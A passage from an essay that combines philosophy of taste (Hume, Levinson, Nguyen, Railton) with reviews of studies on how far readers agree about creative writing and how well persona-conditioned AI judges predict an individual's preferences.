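Jeffrey Wieand replied in 2003 that people can't change their taste very much. He thought the critics' verdict mainly shows them what sort of people they are, since they can judge their own taste by how far they agree with it. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* (2010), an essay on a personal website, supports Levinson's view on the grounds that it is hard to see why anyone should mind falling short of a standard they can't reach and wouldn't benefit from reaching.

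The third step is the weakest, because greater refinement can take away pleasures as well as add them. The essay's example is women with a fourth type of color receptor, who may see clashing patches where others see an even field of paint. In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, Nguyen recalls that he liked fast food and frozen dinners until a trip with a friend taught him to notice more in what he ate. Back in his small town, he enjoyed far fewer of his meals. Nguyen still thinks his life had improved, but somebody who cared mainly about enjoying dinner could reasonably disagree. Also, the people who complete a long education in an art are probably those it suited, so their satisfaction is weaker evidence about everyone else.

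The 2010 essay treats the critics' verdict as a forecast of how much pleasure a typical person could get from a work. Individuals vary, so some will prefer the work that critics correctly rank lower. Suppose people's enjoyment of each work follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and their enjoyment of one work is independent of their enjoyment of the other. If the averages are 3 apart, about 2% of people will have the opposite preference. The figure is 24% if the averages are 1 apart, and 44% if they are only 0.2 apart. Critics would therefore be very helpful in predicting whether someone will prefer Milton or Ogilby, but almost no help in predicting which of two competent wedding speeches they will prefer. Levinson also allows people to differ freely over works that ideal critics rate about equally.

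People with similar taste are an alternative to better judges as guides. According to *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste*, fans of a band can advise one another well about similar bands but may never lead one another to Bach or the Beatles, which nearly everyone could enjoy. The essay has no data on this. The joke ratings described earlier show a related trade-off, since similar people became the better guides only after there were enough shared ratings to identify them.

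Even a reader who could acquire ideal taste might have reason to refuse it. In *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, Riggle (2015) imagines Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart. An ideal critic named Oscar offers him access to all the aesthetic value in the world, and Oliver hesitates. Levinson had worried that ideal critics would all have the same preferences and so lose their individuality. Riggle doubts that this is what troubles Oliver. A woman choosing between Schubert's piano sonatas and Brahms's has no reason to choose Brahms just because someone exactly like her chose Schubert.

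Oliver might lose his attachment to particular works, which Riggle compares to love. The painter Charles Burchfield wrote in his journal that he did not envy Italians their skies, because the countryside around his home was all the beauty he wished for. A critic who told him that Italian skies were finer might have been right, but Burchfield's attachment did not depend on the comparison. The requester's fondness for her canoe story may be a similar attachment. If so, with a better-written speech that left out the story, she would lose something that a judge of general quality has no reason to count.

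### Judging at first hand

Other philosophers object to adopting a critic's judgment even when a person trusts the critic completely. In *Art and Its Objects*, Richard Wollheim gave the name "acquaintance principle" to the idea that a judgment of aesthetic value must rest on one's own experience of the object and can hardly pass from one person to another. Someone who has never heard a piece of music may repeat an expert's opinion that it is brilliant, but it would be odd for them to present that opinion as their own judgment.

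Nguyen separates this demand from a demand for autonomy, which requires people to reach their aesthetic judgments by using their own abilities. Two invented characters show the difference. Brandon visits museums with an audio guide, looks for every detail it mentions and nothing else, and accepts a judgment only once he can see what the guide means. He has seen the paintings but lets someone else do his thinking. Kate thinks hard about every film she watches, but she also decides for herself that a new Tarantino film is clever, without having seen it, because his earlier ones were. Nguyen would trust Brandon's individual judgments more than Kate's guess, but he thinks Kate has a much richer life with art.

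In science, people happily rely on experts whose reasons they can't follow, provided they have good grounds for trusting them. Nguyen explains why art is different by comparing appreciation to playing a game. A runner tries to reach the finish line but would gain nothing by taking a taxi there, because the point of the race is the running. A reader tries to judge a poem correctly for the sake of the attention and thought that this takes, so copying the answer from a critic defeats the purpose. In *Art as a Shelter from Science*, he describes the rules of appreciation as something people constructed to protect this activity.

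The explanation still lets people rely on others in many ways. Reading a critic to decide which film to watch is fine, because critics are good at finding films that reward attention. A friend who insists that a dull album is a masterpiece gives a listener reason to play it again, but not to simply adopt the friend's opinion. Art historians may also defer to one another about a painting's style, since they need correct answers for their research. Nguyen objects to ending an argument about a film by pointing out that 83% of critics liked it.

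Fileva (2023), in *My Delicate Taste*, discusses a harder case from Rebecca West's novel *The Fountain Overflows*. Miss Beevor, a music teacher, believes that her pupil Cordelia is a genius. They visit Fechter, a far better judge. The girl's playing angers him, and he tells Miss Beevor that people like her deserve punishment for encouraging pupils with no ear. Fileva thinks a reasonable teacher would conclude, on Fechter's word alone, that Cordelia is no genius. Miss Beevor already has first-hand experience, having heard the playing many times. She also has to make a decision about a child's career, and a wrong one would do harm. Her devotion to the girl is another reason to trust someone else's judgment, as pride in a speech might be for the person who requested it.

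These cases suggest that whether someone needs to judge a text for herself depends on what the judgment is for. Nobody can enjoy a poem on the requester's behalf. But if she wants to know whether eighty guests will follow the canoe story, she needs a correct answer, which she can reasonably take from someone who knows.

The principles also don't prevent other people from predicting her response. Nguyen mentions a proposal by the philosopher Aaron Meskin that a recommendation only tells people how likely they are to judge a work favorably themselves. Kate could be right that she will find the new film clever, but her mistake is to state this prediction as if it were a judgment of the film. A stand-in who says "she will like the second draft" is also making a prediction, which can be accurate even though the stand-in can't appreciate the speech for her.

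### What a fully informed self would want

Benefit raises a different problem, because a person can enjoy something and be worse off for it. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed an account of a person's good in two 1986 papers, *Facts and Values* and *Moral Realism*. His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, will make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of his body, mind and circumstances, and no errors in his reasoning. On Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them, even though Lonnie himself doesn't want them.

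The informed self gives advice for the person as they are. If the requester always loses her temper on the telephone, her informed self would want her to write to a friend instead of calling, even though the informed self might handle the call well. Copying what an ideal version of herself would do could therefore harm her. The same objection applies to a reader who takes up whatever an ideal critic enjoys.

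Railton also requires a person's good to connect with what that person could care about. He thought an idea of someone's good would be intolerably alienated if it didn't appeal to them even when they were rational and knew the facts. This is why his adviser is an informed version of the same person. A stranger who knew every fact about the quarrel but prized harmony above everything else would recommend an apology, even if the requester, knowing the same facts, would rather lose the friend than pretend to be sorry.

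David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that anyone could have all the information the account requires. To compare two lives fairly, the adviser must know what each is like from the inside. But some lives depend on not knowing about others. A member of an Amish community who has never known any other way of life experiences it differently from someone who remembers living in a city. Even if the adviser could live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end, Sobel argued, the adviser would still be weighing the lives from one viewpoint, which might not be fair to each. An adviser used to perfect knowledge might even regard the ordinary person's condition as people now regard severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

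In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati questioned the adviser's authority. To understand from the inside how a solitary person enjoys solitude and how a sociable person enjoys company, the adviser would need traits that don't fit together in one character. Someone who had taken in every possible life might also have little in common with the person who needed the advice, so it is unclear why that person should care what the adviser wants for her. The adviser's knowledge alone doesn't give her a reason to care, because a stranger can be well informed too.

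Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, raises a similar difficulty about taste. People's character and life history affect how they respond to art, and refining their taste can change their character, so they are unlikely to know how an ideal version of themselves would respond to a given work.

These objections are strongest against Railton's account as a definition of a person's good, which has to cover choices between whole lives. An adviser choosing between two replies to a friend needs to know much less, such as how the friend is likely to react to each, whether the friend has a history of bullying, and how the requester has felt after earlier quarrels. Learning this would not turn the adviser into a different person. Rosati's question still applies, because someone has to decide how much the friendship matters compared with an unfair apology, and the facts alone don't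 settle that.

Tonight the requester has the right concerns, but she may lack the facts or be too angry to think about them. A counselor who has seen a hundred such quarrels knows more about how they end but may care about different things. Neither is clearly the better judge of which reply will do the requester good. A close friend who knows her history might judge better than either, if the friend can set aside any opinion of the other woman.

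The requester herself, a month later, seems an even better judge, since she will know what happened and will still be much the same person. But she will have seen the result of only one reply, and her concerns may have changed to suit it. She may be glad she made peace, or may have stopped missing a friendship that ended, so she could approve of either reply afterwards. Her later approval is better evidence than her reaction on the night, but it can't show that the other reply would have been worse.

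An outsider can also help without giving a verdict. Hume observed that many people who would miss a fine stroke on their own can enjoy it once someone points it out. A counselor can point out that the friend had only two days' notice, or describe how apologies to bullies tend to turn out, and then let the requester read both replies again. She still judges for herself, but with more of the knowledge that Railton's adviser would have.

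## How far readers agree on the quality of creative writing

Hume expected qualified critics to reach a joint verdict, at least when one work was much better than another. Researchers have since given the same stories to many readers and measured how often the readers agreed. None of these readers had requested the stories, so the results concern general quality and the readers' own liking. They are still relevant to the person who requested a story, because a panel can predict her taste only to the extent that its members share it.

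### Two panels and two winners

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gave an expert panel and a lay panel the same texts to compare. The experts were 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. The lay panel was 516 college-educated people from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants.

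The MFA writers also wrote the human texts. Each was an excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Kazuo Ishiguro. Each writer received 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style and an outline of the excerpt's content. Three language models released in 2024 received the same material as a prompt. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned one of these models, GPT-4o, by training it further on the complete works of a single author. They did this for 30 living authors.

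Readers saw one human and one AI excerpt, without labels, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its style. Three MFA-trained readers and about 20 lay readers judged each pair, and nobody judged their own work. In total, readers made 10,920 judgments.

| Text and question | MFA-trained readers choosing AI | κ among them | Lay readers choosing AI | κ among them |
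|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, quality | 27% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted AI, style | 29% | 0.58 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 58% | 0.67 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 74% | 0.54 | 80% | 0.26 |

The percentages for prompted text come from the researchers' odds ratios, whose square root gives the odds of choosing the AI excerpt.

The two panels reached opposite verdicts on the quality of prompted text, though they judged the same 150 pairs. The MFA writers preferred the human authors' text by a wide margin, while the lay readers on Prolific preferred the chatbots' text, so a developer's conclusion would depend on which panel they hired. Combining the panels doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on how they are weighted. The AI text wins 53% of the time if every judgment counts equally, since lay readers outnumbered experts by 19 to 3 on each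 pair, but only 42% if each panel counts equally.

Part of the difference seems to come from how the panels reacted to typical chatbot prose. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. MFA-trained readers were less likely to choose a prompted excerpt the more strongly Pangram flagged it, while lay readers showed no such aversion. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of the effect among MFA-trained readers.

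The results for fine-tuned text suggest that the experts did not agree only because they all recognized and disliked machine prose. Once most of the telltale signs of AI writing were gone, their agreement on quality rose from κ = 0.41 to 0.67. They chose the AI excerpt only 58% of the time, so they were agreeing about particular excerpts rather than simply favoring one kind of author. Their similar training may explain some of the agreement, since they all came from the same small world of writing programs.

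A κ of 0.08 is very low. It means that two lay readers would choose the same excerpt in about 55% of pairs, compared with 77% for two MFA-trained readers. But a large panel can still give a repeatable result. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how closely the average of *n* judges would match the average of another *n* like them:

reliability = nκ / (1 + (n − 1)κ)

With κ used in place of the correlation between two judges, the consistency of a panel is 0.62 for 19 lay readers and 0.68 for three MFA-trained readers. A lay panel six times as large is therefore nearly as consistent as the expert panel, but the two panels reach different judgments.

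### One preference model per reader

Earlier comparisons of human and AI stories had also produced conflicting results. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, suggested that the studies disagreed because their readers valued different things. They collected five datasets containing 1,471 stories and the ratings of 101 readers. For four of the datasets, they report how often readers preferred the AI stories:

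| Human writers | AI writers | Readers | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average writers of film synopses | One small fine-tuned model | Business students | 57.6% |
| Writing students | 12 language models | Writing students | 23.0% |
| The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | Literary experts | 13.1% |
| *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | Literary experts | 2.2% |

Marco and colleagues then built a separate preference model for each of the 101 readers. They measured 17 features of every story, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary, ease of reading, changes in emotional tone, and how predictable the text was to a language model. For each pair of stories a reader had scored differently, they calculated the difference in these features. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict from those differences which story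 the reader had scored higher.

The researchers next measured how heavily each reader's model relied on each feature, which gave every reader a profile of 17 numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorted the profiles into two groups without using information about who was an expert.

One cluster contained mostly lay readers, whose models relied on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The AI synopses that the business students often preferred had longer, more complex sentences but were still easy to read. The other cluster contained mostly critics and professional writers, whose models gave more weight to the range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and emotional tone. The human stories these readers favored were less cheerful than the AI ones, and their adjacent sentences were less alike. The writing students were split between the clusters.

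This could explain why an AI story that pleases business students fails with critics. However, the datasets also used different stories. The business students read synopses of about 80 words, while the critics read Pron's much longer synopses or stories from *The New Yorker*. A feature can matter in a reader's model only if it varies among the stories that person read, so some of the difference between the clusters may come from the stories rather than the readers. The table has a similar problem, because the more expert judges also read more accomplished human writers.

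The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues avoids this difficulty because both panels judged the same pairs. It supports the main claim that trained and untrained readers can want different things from the same text, but it can't show how much of the gap between the older studies comes from this difference.

Whether readers prefer AI writing depends on the model as well as the reader. In the study with writing students, GPT-4 had the highest average scores and beat the human writers on most criteria. The overall figure of 23% is low because it also includes much weaker models.

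A developer looking for stand-in judges could use the two clusters to roughly match a panel to the person who requested the text. Someone who reads like a critic probably needs different judges from someone who reads like a business student. But two clusters can't represent all the differences among 101 people, and the 17 features leave out much of what makes a text personal.

### Which qualities readers agree on

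Readers who disagree about a whole story might still agree about parts of it. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, gathered published measurements of human agreement on hundreds of qualities of texts. The following examples from their tables all concern creative writing or humor:

| Question | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Does a television scene contain parody? | Trained coders | α = 0.82 |
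| Is the narrator unreliable? | Experts | κ = 0.71–0.75 |
| Does the story pass a test of its theme? | Experts | κ = 0.66 |
| Does it pass a test of its ending? | Experts | κ = 0.48 |
| Does it pass tests of originality? | Experts | κ = 0.40–0.41 |
| Does it pass a test of its characters? | Experts | κ = 0.31 |
| Does it pass a test of coherence? | Experts | κ = 0.27 |
| How original is a joke? | Comedians | κ = 0.19 |
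| How funny is a short text? | 20 raters per text | α = 0.12 |

In these examples, people agree most about what a text contains and least about how well it works. Coders can usually tell whether a scene is a parody, but they may not agree on whether it is a good one. This matters to a developer who wants to replace one broad question with a checklist. Outsiders can reliably check whether a wedding speech includes a joke, but if they have to judge whether the joke is funny, most of the original disagreement will return.

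The five rows about stories come from an influential 2024 study of expert judgments. It used 14 yes-or-no tests of a story's craft, adapted from the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, a long-established psychological test. Three experts applied them to each of 48 stories, 12 from *The New Yorker* and 36 from AI models. By Marco and colleagues' count, an expert gave an AI story more passes than a human story in only 2% of comparisons. Yet the experts often disagreed about which tests a story passed, even though they agreed that the human stories were better as a group. The AI models are now far out of date, so this near-unanimity is weak evidence of how experts would compare two good drafts today.

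Spangher and colleagues classify agreement on "parody craft and voice fidelity" as moderate, citing the style task in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment. That classification reflects the MFA-trained readers, whose κ was 0.54 to 0.58. Lay readers doing the same task reached only 0.10 to 0.26, which would count as low. Both groups also had the author's original passage as a common reference, which readers judging a parody on its own don't have.

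The tables also include a high α, 0.83, for ten poets who rated the creativity of 205 poems. This measures the reliability of the ten poets' average rating. By the Spearman–Brown formula, it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.33 between two individual poets, so one poet would be a much less dependable judge than the ten together.

Spangher and colleagues collected these figures to interpret an experiment on language models. One model labeled texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. The researchers gave a second model 30 of the labeled texts and had it infer the concept. They then checked whether applying the inferred concept to new texts produced the same labels. They repeated this with 14 models of varying ability and 1,270 concepts, and projected how success would change as models became more capable.

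For 65 concepts, models' success at conveying the concept to each other leveled off below what the best models achieved with simple mechanical rules. Many of these concepts depend on identity or membership of a social group, such as a comedian's persona or the target of a satire. The researchers found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and people agreed moderately or highly (0.40 or above) on 28 of those, or 76%. Among 679 other concepts with published measurements, human agreement was low for 53%. People agree fairly well on most of the measured concepts that models fail to convey to each other, and often disagree about ones that models convey more easily.

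This is some reason not to assume that a model judge with a detailed written rubric can replace a human panel. People might share an understanding of who a joke is aimed at that the rubric fails to convey to the model. But none of the 37 concepts came from the set on creative writing. Most were about humor, and the rest were about news or scientific peer review. Many of the human studies measured something only loosely related to the concept, and the 2024 story tests alone supplied 131 of the 357 low ratings among the other concepts.

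The test material also accounts for some of the models' difficulty. The original humor tests used short jokes from Reddit, which have little room for a persona or a recurring gag. When the researchers switched to longer humor pieces, two models they tested conveyed the difficult concepts noticeably better. So at least some of the 65 failures don't reflect permanent limits on what models can communicate.

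How far people agree also depends on who they are. In one study that Spangher and colleagues cite, trained annotators agreed well about whom a dark-humor meme targeted (κ = 0.72). In another, viewers' political ideology affected whether they thought the comedian Stephen Colbert's satire was sincere. Panel members with similar politics could agree closely about a satirical text and still misjudge how a requester with different politics would read it.

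### What a crowd's votes represent

Developers who want far more judgments than a paid panel can provide sometimes use votes that people have already cast. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tests automated judges on stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories based on ideas others post, and readers upvote the stories they like. The test contains 2,480 pairs of stories, and a judge gets a pair right by picking the story with more upvotes. Another 43,827 pairs are available for training. *LitBench* is still used to evaluate model judges, for example in *EnGRICH* (2026).

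Raw vote counts favor older stories, which have had more time to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore paired stories only when the more popular one had appeared later. They also required at least ten upvotes for each story and a gap of at least 25% between the two counts. Longer stories had more votes in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until the longer story was as likely as the shorter one to have more votes.

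Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model in the 2025 test, matched the votes in 73% of pairs. Several small open models matched them in only 56% to 60%, while models trained on the larger collection reached 78%. The κ values are about 0.46 for Claude and 0.56 for the trained models.

These figures look much better than the agreement between lay readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, but predicting a vote total is easier than matching another reader's judgment. A total combines many people's reactions, so much of their private taste and noise cancels out. The researchers also left out close contests. A judge that predicts the crowd's total 78% of the time could still predict any one voter's choice poorly, and the totals do not show who voted for what.

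A smaller experiment with individual readers gave a weaker result. Fein and colleagues had two language models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used a trained judge to pick the best and worst. They showed these to 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain, who chose the judge's favorite 57% of the time and its least favorite 41%. The comparison should have been easy, since the two stories came from opposite ends of a ranking of 64. The best general-purpose model did no better than chance.

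Several things could explain the drop from 78%. The judge was trained on stories written by people but was now ranking stories written by AI, and the crowd workers may have had different tastes from Reddit's users. Individual choices also reflect private taste and noise, which average out in vote totals. A developer can't assume that a judge that predicts crowd votes well will also predict a single reader's choices well.

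It is also unclear how far upvotes measure quality. Fein and colleagues note that people upvote partly for social reasons, including altruism, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. The researchers also read 50 pairs themselves and found that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline. Those are good qualities in a short story on a forum, but they don't help a requester who wants a supportive reply about a quarrel.

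### The argument against pooling

Many developers train models on the combined preferences of large numbers of raters. Critics argue that this produces writing that suits nobody, because an average of many people's tastes may not match any one person's.

Suppose readers score three drafts of a wedding speech out of 10. Half give a rambling, affectionate draft 9 and a spare, formal draft 3, while the other half do the opposite. Everyone gives a pleasant, generic draft 7. The generic draft has the highest average, 7 against 6 for each of the others, although it is nobody's favorite. A model trained to maximize the average score would learn to write more speeches like it.

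When a developer selects drafts by shared taste instead of the requester's own lasting taste, the requester loses more as the number of drafts grows. In the earlier rating model with shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, if the developer picks the better of two drafts, she likes the result only about 0.15 standard deviations less than if her lasting taste had been used. If the developer picks the best of 10,000, the difference is about 1.0 standard deviations. The crowd's favorite among so many drafts will usually be good, but it is unlikely to be the one she would have liked most.

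Hiring better-read raters doesn't answer the objection, because averaging their choices would still replace one common taste with another. A developer who throws away the record of which rater made which choice can't find out how much the raters differed.

There is some evidence that training on preferences makes writing less distinctive. Marco and colleagues cite research in which such training reduced models' linguistic originality by about 30%, measured by how much of a text can be pieced together from existing web pages. This is consistent with the argument about pooling but doesn't establish it, because most individual readers could still want less original writing, and training on one person's preferences might also reduce originality.

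Defenders of pooling reply that readers do share a standard of good writing. Fein and colleagues point out that MFA programs assign very similar reading lists, and that expert writers agreed closely when ranking poetry and prose in the psychologist Teresa Amabile's 1982 research. Spangher and colleagues' tables include a later study in which 13 experts rated the creativity of student writing, and any two experts' ratings correlated between 0.66 and 0.79. The agreement among Chakrabarty and colleagues' MFA-trained readers also supports a common standard. These last two results compare individual experts, so averaging can't have created the agreement.

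The reply refutes the view that quality is purely personal, but it doesn't show that the requester shares the experts' standard. People who study the same books in similar programs will probably learn to value similar things, and in the experiment with prompted text, most choices by college-educated readers went against the experts' preference. Experts can therefore share a real standard that is still a poor basis for choosing her speech.

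Pooling readers' judgments is easiest to defend as a way to reject drafts that nearly everyone finds confusing or dull. The argument against it is much stronger when only competent drafts remain.

### Private taste or noise

Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected lay readers to agree less than experts, and they attribute the low κ to diverse tastes. That is plausible, but a low κ isn't enough to show it. Two people might choose different excerpts because each has a firm preference, or because neither has much of one and both are close to guessing, and their choices would look the same either way.

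Under the earlier rating model, the cause of the low agreement determines whether a requester's own judgment or a large panel's average is the better guide to her lasting taste. Her own judgment is better if most of the disagreement is private taste, and the panel's average is better if nearly all of it is noise.

To tell private taste from guessing, researchers need to show the same people the same pairs again, as Leder and colleagues did with artworks and faces. A reader with a firm private taste would repeat her choices, while one who was guessing would change about half of them. The κ values in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment measure agreement between readers, so they can't distinguish the two.

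To limit carelessness, the researchers asked everyone to justify each choice in two or three sentences, and excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations. But a conscientious reader can still find two excerpts almost equally good, pick one more or less at random, and then write a sensible explanation.

The lay readers chose the AI excerpts 57% of the time, which means that they had a weak shared preference of their own. Noise can't account for the difference between the two panels, because lay readers who had the experts' taste but were less consistent would still have leaned toward the human excerpts, only by a smaller margin. It is not known how much of the disagreement among the lay readers was stable.

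Marco and colleagues' individual models offer another possible approach. If a model trained on some of a reader's choices can predict her other choices, those choices must have followed some pattern. But Marco and colleagues derived the pairs from scores that each reader had already given to individual stories. If a reader scored one story too high because she was in a good mood, that story would win most of its pairs, including those the model had not seen. The model could then predict her choices equally well whether they reflected a passing mood or a lasting taste. A fairer test would use choices that the reader made separately, which is possible with datasets of individual readers' choices such as LiteraryTaste.

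## Tests that score stand-ins against the person's own choices

To test a stand-in, researchers collect one reader's choices, hide some of them, and ask the stand-in to predict the hidden ones.

Most of the stand-ins in these tests are persona-conditioned judges. In the simplest version, a researcher gives a language model facts about a person, the person's description of their own tastes, or some of their earlier choices, and asks which of two answers the person would prefer. In more elaborate versions, the model first uses the earlier choices to write a profile or a list of criteria. Researchers can also train a model directly on the choices. Judges are usually scored on accuracy, but even an ideal judge would score below 100% because the person's own choices are noisy.

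### Strangers and GPT-4 with the same profile

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) compared how well people and a language model could predict a stranger's survey answers from a short profile. The two-answer questions came from Pew Research surveys of Americans, and each respondent's real answer was known. The profile gave the respondent's age, sex, education, income, religion, political party and a few similar facts. Thirty Americans each read 30 profiles and predicted the answers, with three people judging each of 300 items. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, did the same task.

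| Stand-in | Matched the respondent's answer |
|---|---|
| One outsider | 59.6% |
| Majority of three outsiders | 63.3% |
| GPT-4 | 62.3% |

Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 and the three outsiders differed by only three items, so they did about equally well. Two outsiders given the same profile agreed on only about 60% of items, and taking a majority vote removed some of their errors.

These were opinion questions, not creative texts. A person's party and religion are probably better predictors of their political opinions than of which of two wedding speeches they would like, so outsiders with a similar profile might do worse at judging speeches.

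Dong and colleagues blame thin profiles for much of the error. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, doesn't help much in predicting what they like to drink. A better model can't recover information that the profile doesn't contain, but it may detect that the information is missing. The researchers therefore asked GPT-4 to state its confidence in each prediction from 1 to 100, and analyzed its high-confidence predictions separately, using a threshold of 80.

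GPT-4 was highly confident about 48 of the 300 survey items and got 38 of those right (79%). The outsiders were highly confident about 42 and got 30 right (71%). These samples are too small to show that GPT-4 was better. On the other 252 items, GPT-4 was right only 59% of the time, so most of its predictions were little better than guesses.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 on people's choices between chatbot replies. Its accuracy was 73% over all 991 pairs and about 90% on the 120 pairs where it was highly confident. A judge with no profile of the person reached 68.5% over all pairs. Most of the accuracy therefore came from recognizing which reply was better in general, and a judge may also be confident because one reply is clearly better. Filtering by confidence could then remove the close calls, such as a choice between three competent speeches, for which a developer needs to know the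 requester's taste.

### Sixty readers and their own choices

A more relevant test uses creative writing. For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) hired 60 people through the freelancing website Upwork. Each person answered a survey about their reading habits and tastes, then read 100 pairs of passages and chose the one they preferred in each pair. The passages were about 150 words long and came from old and recent fiction, Reddit stories, poems and stories by expert writers. In 600 of the study's 2,000 pairs, a language model wrote one of the passages.

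Three people read each set of 100 pairs. Their agreement (κ) averaged 0.14 and ranged from −0.02 to 0.38 across the sets, close to the low agreement among lay readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment. At the average κ, two readers would choose the same passage in about 57% of pairs. The readers did share one leaning, since only six of the 60 preferred human-written passages to AI ones.

Chung and colleagues report that a model trained on 90 of one reader's choices predicted that reader's other ten with 75.8% accuracy. Another model, trained on the majority choice of each group of three readers, predicted the majority's choice on new pairs with 67.7% accuracy. Because the two models predicted different things, these figures don't show that personal models are eight points more accurate than a general one. A fair comparison would have both models predict the same reader's choices.

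The scoring method also inflated the first figure. The researchers trained each model for ten rounds, tested it after every round, and kept the best result. Each test of a personal model covered only ten pairs. If ten people tossed coins to predict ten choices, the luckiest would get about 7.4 right on average. The actual inflation must be smaller, because successive rounds of training produce similar models, but it could still be large. Each test of the collective model covered about 200 pairs, and with that many, the luckiest of ten coin-tossers would average only about 55%.

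A simpler statistical model predicted about 62% of a reader's choices, and the researchers did not select the best round for it. The personal models' true accuracy may be much closer to 62% than to 75.8%.

Readers' descriptions of their own tastes were of limited use. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly predicted 61% of a reader's choices when given that reader's survey answers and demographic details. It did equally well with a profile that another model had written from 90 of the reader's past choices, and having both didn't improve its predictions. With only five past choices as examples, it predicted about 56% correctly.

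Even 61% may not reflect any knowledge of the reader. With no information about the readers, o4-mini predicted the majority's choice roughly 68% of the time, about as well as the trained collective model. Given how often the readers agreed, a judge with that accuracy would also match a single reader in at least 60% of pairs. Chung and colleagues did not test how well a judge without a profile predicts individual choices, so it is unclear whether the survey answers or the written profiles helped.

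Readers' choices showed some signs of stable taste. The researchers had a language model rate every passage for qualities such as suspense and use of dialogue, then grouped readers by the qualities they seemed to favor. One group's choices favored suspense, and all nine of its readers had said they enjoyed crime fiction, mysteries or thrillers. But most readers' preferences were mild, and these patterns don't show how much of the disagreement came from private taste rather than noise. The same dataset could give a better answer if researchers used one set of pairs to decide when to stop training and another to test, and included a judge that knew nothing about the reader.

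### Learning from an annotator's reasons

A list of choices doesn't explain why someone made them. The researchers behind *PERSONAJUDGE* tested whether a model could predict a person's judgments better if it also had their reasons. They worked with 32 professional annotators, who made 4,200 judgments in total. The procedure had four steps:

1. An annotator reads a conversation and two possible chatbot replies, then picks the more helpful reply or marks the pair as neutral. In a separate task, the annotator picks the more harmless reply. Software logs mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and pauses.
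2. The annotator watches a replay of the session and explains the decision aloud.
3. The researchers keep 60 of the annotator's 100 judgments for testing and draw one to eight examples from the other 40.
4. A language model receives these examples and a new conversation. It predicts whether the annotator had a preference and, if so, for which reply.

The examples always included the annotator's verdicts. Some versions added the reasons, the interface logs or both. The table shows accuracy averaged over four models and, where there were examples, over different numbers of examples. Guessing among the three possible verdicts would give 33%.

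| What the model received | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Verdicts | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Verdicts and interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Verdicts, logs and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Reasons helped in both tasks, while the logs made predictions worse. A long pause could mean that the annotator was thinking hard or had stepped away, so raw logs may mostly add noise. Summaries of the same behavior, such as how often someone reread a reply, might work better.

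The largest gain was 9.9 percentage points on harmlessness, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 48.2% without examples to 58.1% with eight explained examples. The same setup gained 5.8 points on helpfulness. But the researchers tried 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of information, and the average gain was 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, three combinations showed a reliable gain on harmlessness and none did on helpfulness.

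Some of the improvement came from knowing the individual. When the examples came from another annotator, accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness. One example made little or no difference on harmlessness, and in both tasks the advantage was larger with eight examples than with one.

Yet on average, always guessing an annotator's most common verdict worked about as well as the personalized predictions. In the harmlessness task, annotators marked 44% of pairs as neutral, while models given no examples chose neutral about 2% of the time or less. Much of what the models learned from the examples may have been to choose neutral more often.

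The more often an annotator disagreed with the others who had judged the same pairs, the less accurately the models predicted that annotator's choices. The correlation was −0.46 for harmlessness and −0.68 for helpfulness. Annotators who often chose neutral were also hard to predict, especially on helpfulness. Average accuracy on helpfulness ranged from 39% to 66% across individual annotators.

The researchers looked separately at cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority of the three people who judged a pair. The models matched the annotator's own verdict in 36% to 37% of these cases. The researchers note that predicting the majority verdict would score zero here, and guessing at random among three verdicts would score 33%. Persona-conditioned judges therefore did poorly for the same people an ordinary panel serves badly.

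### People judging replies to their own messages

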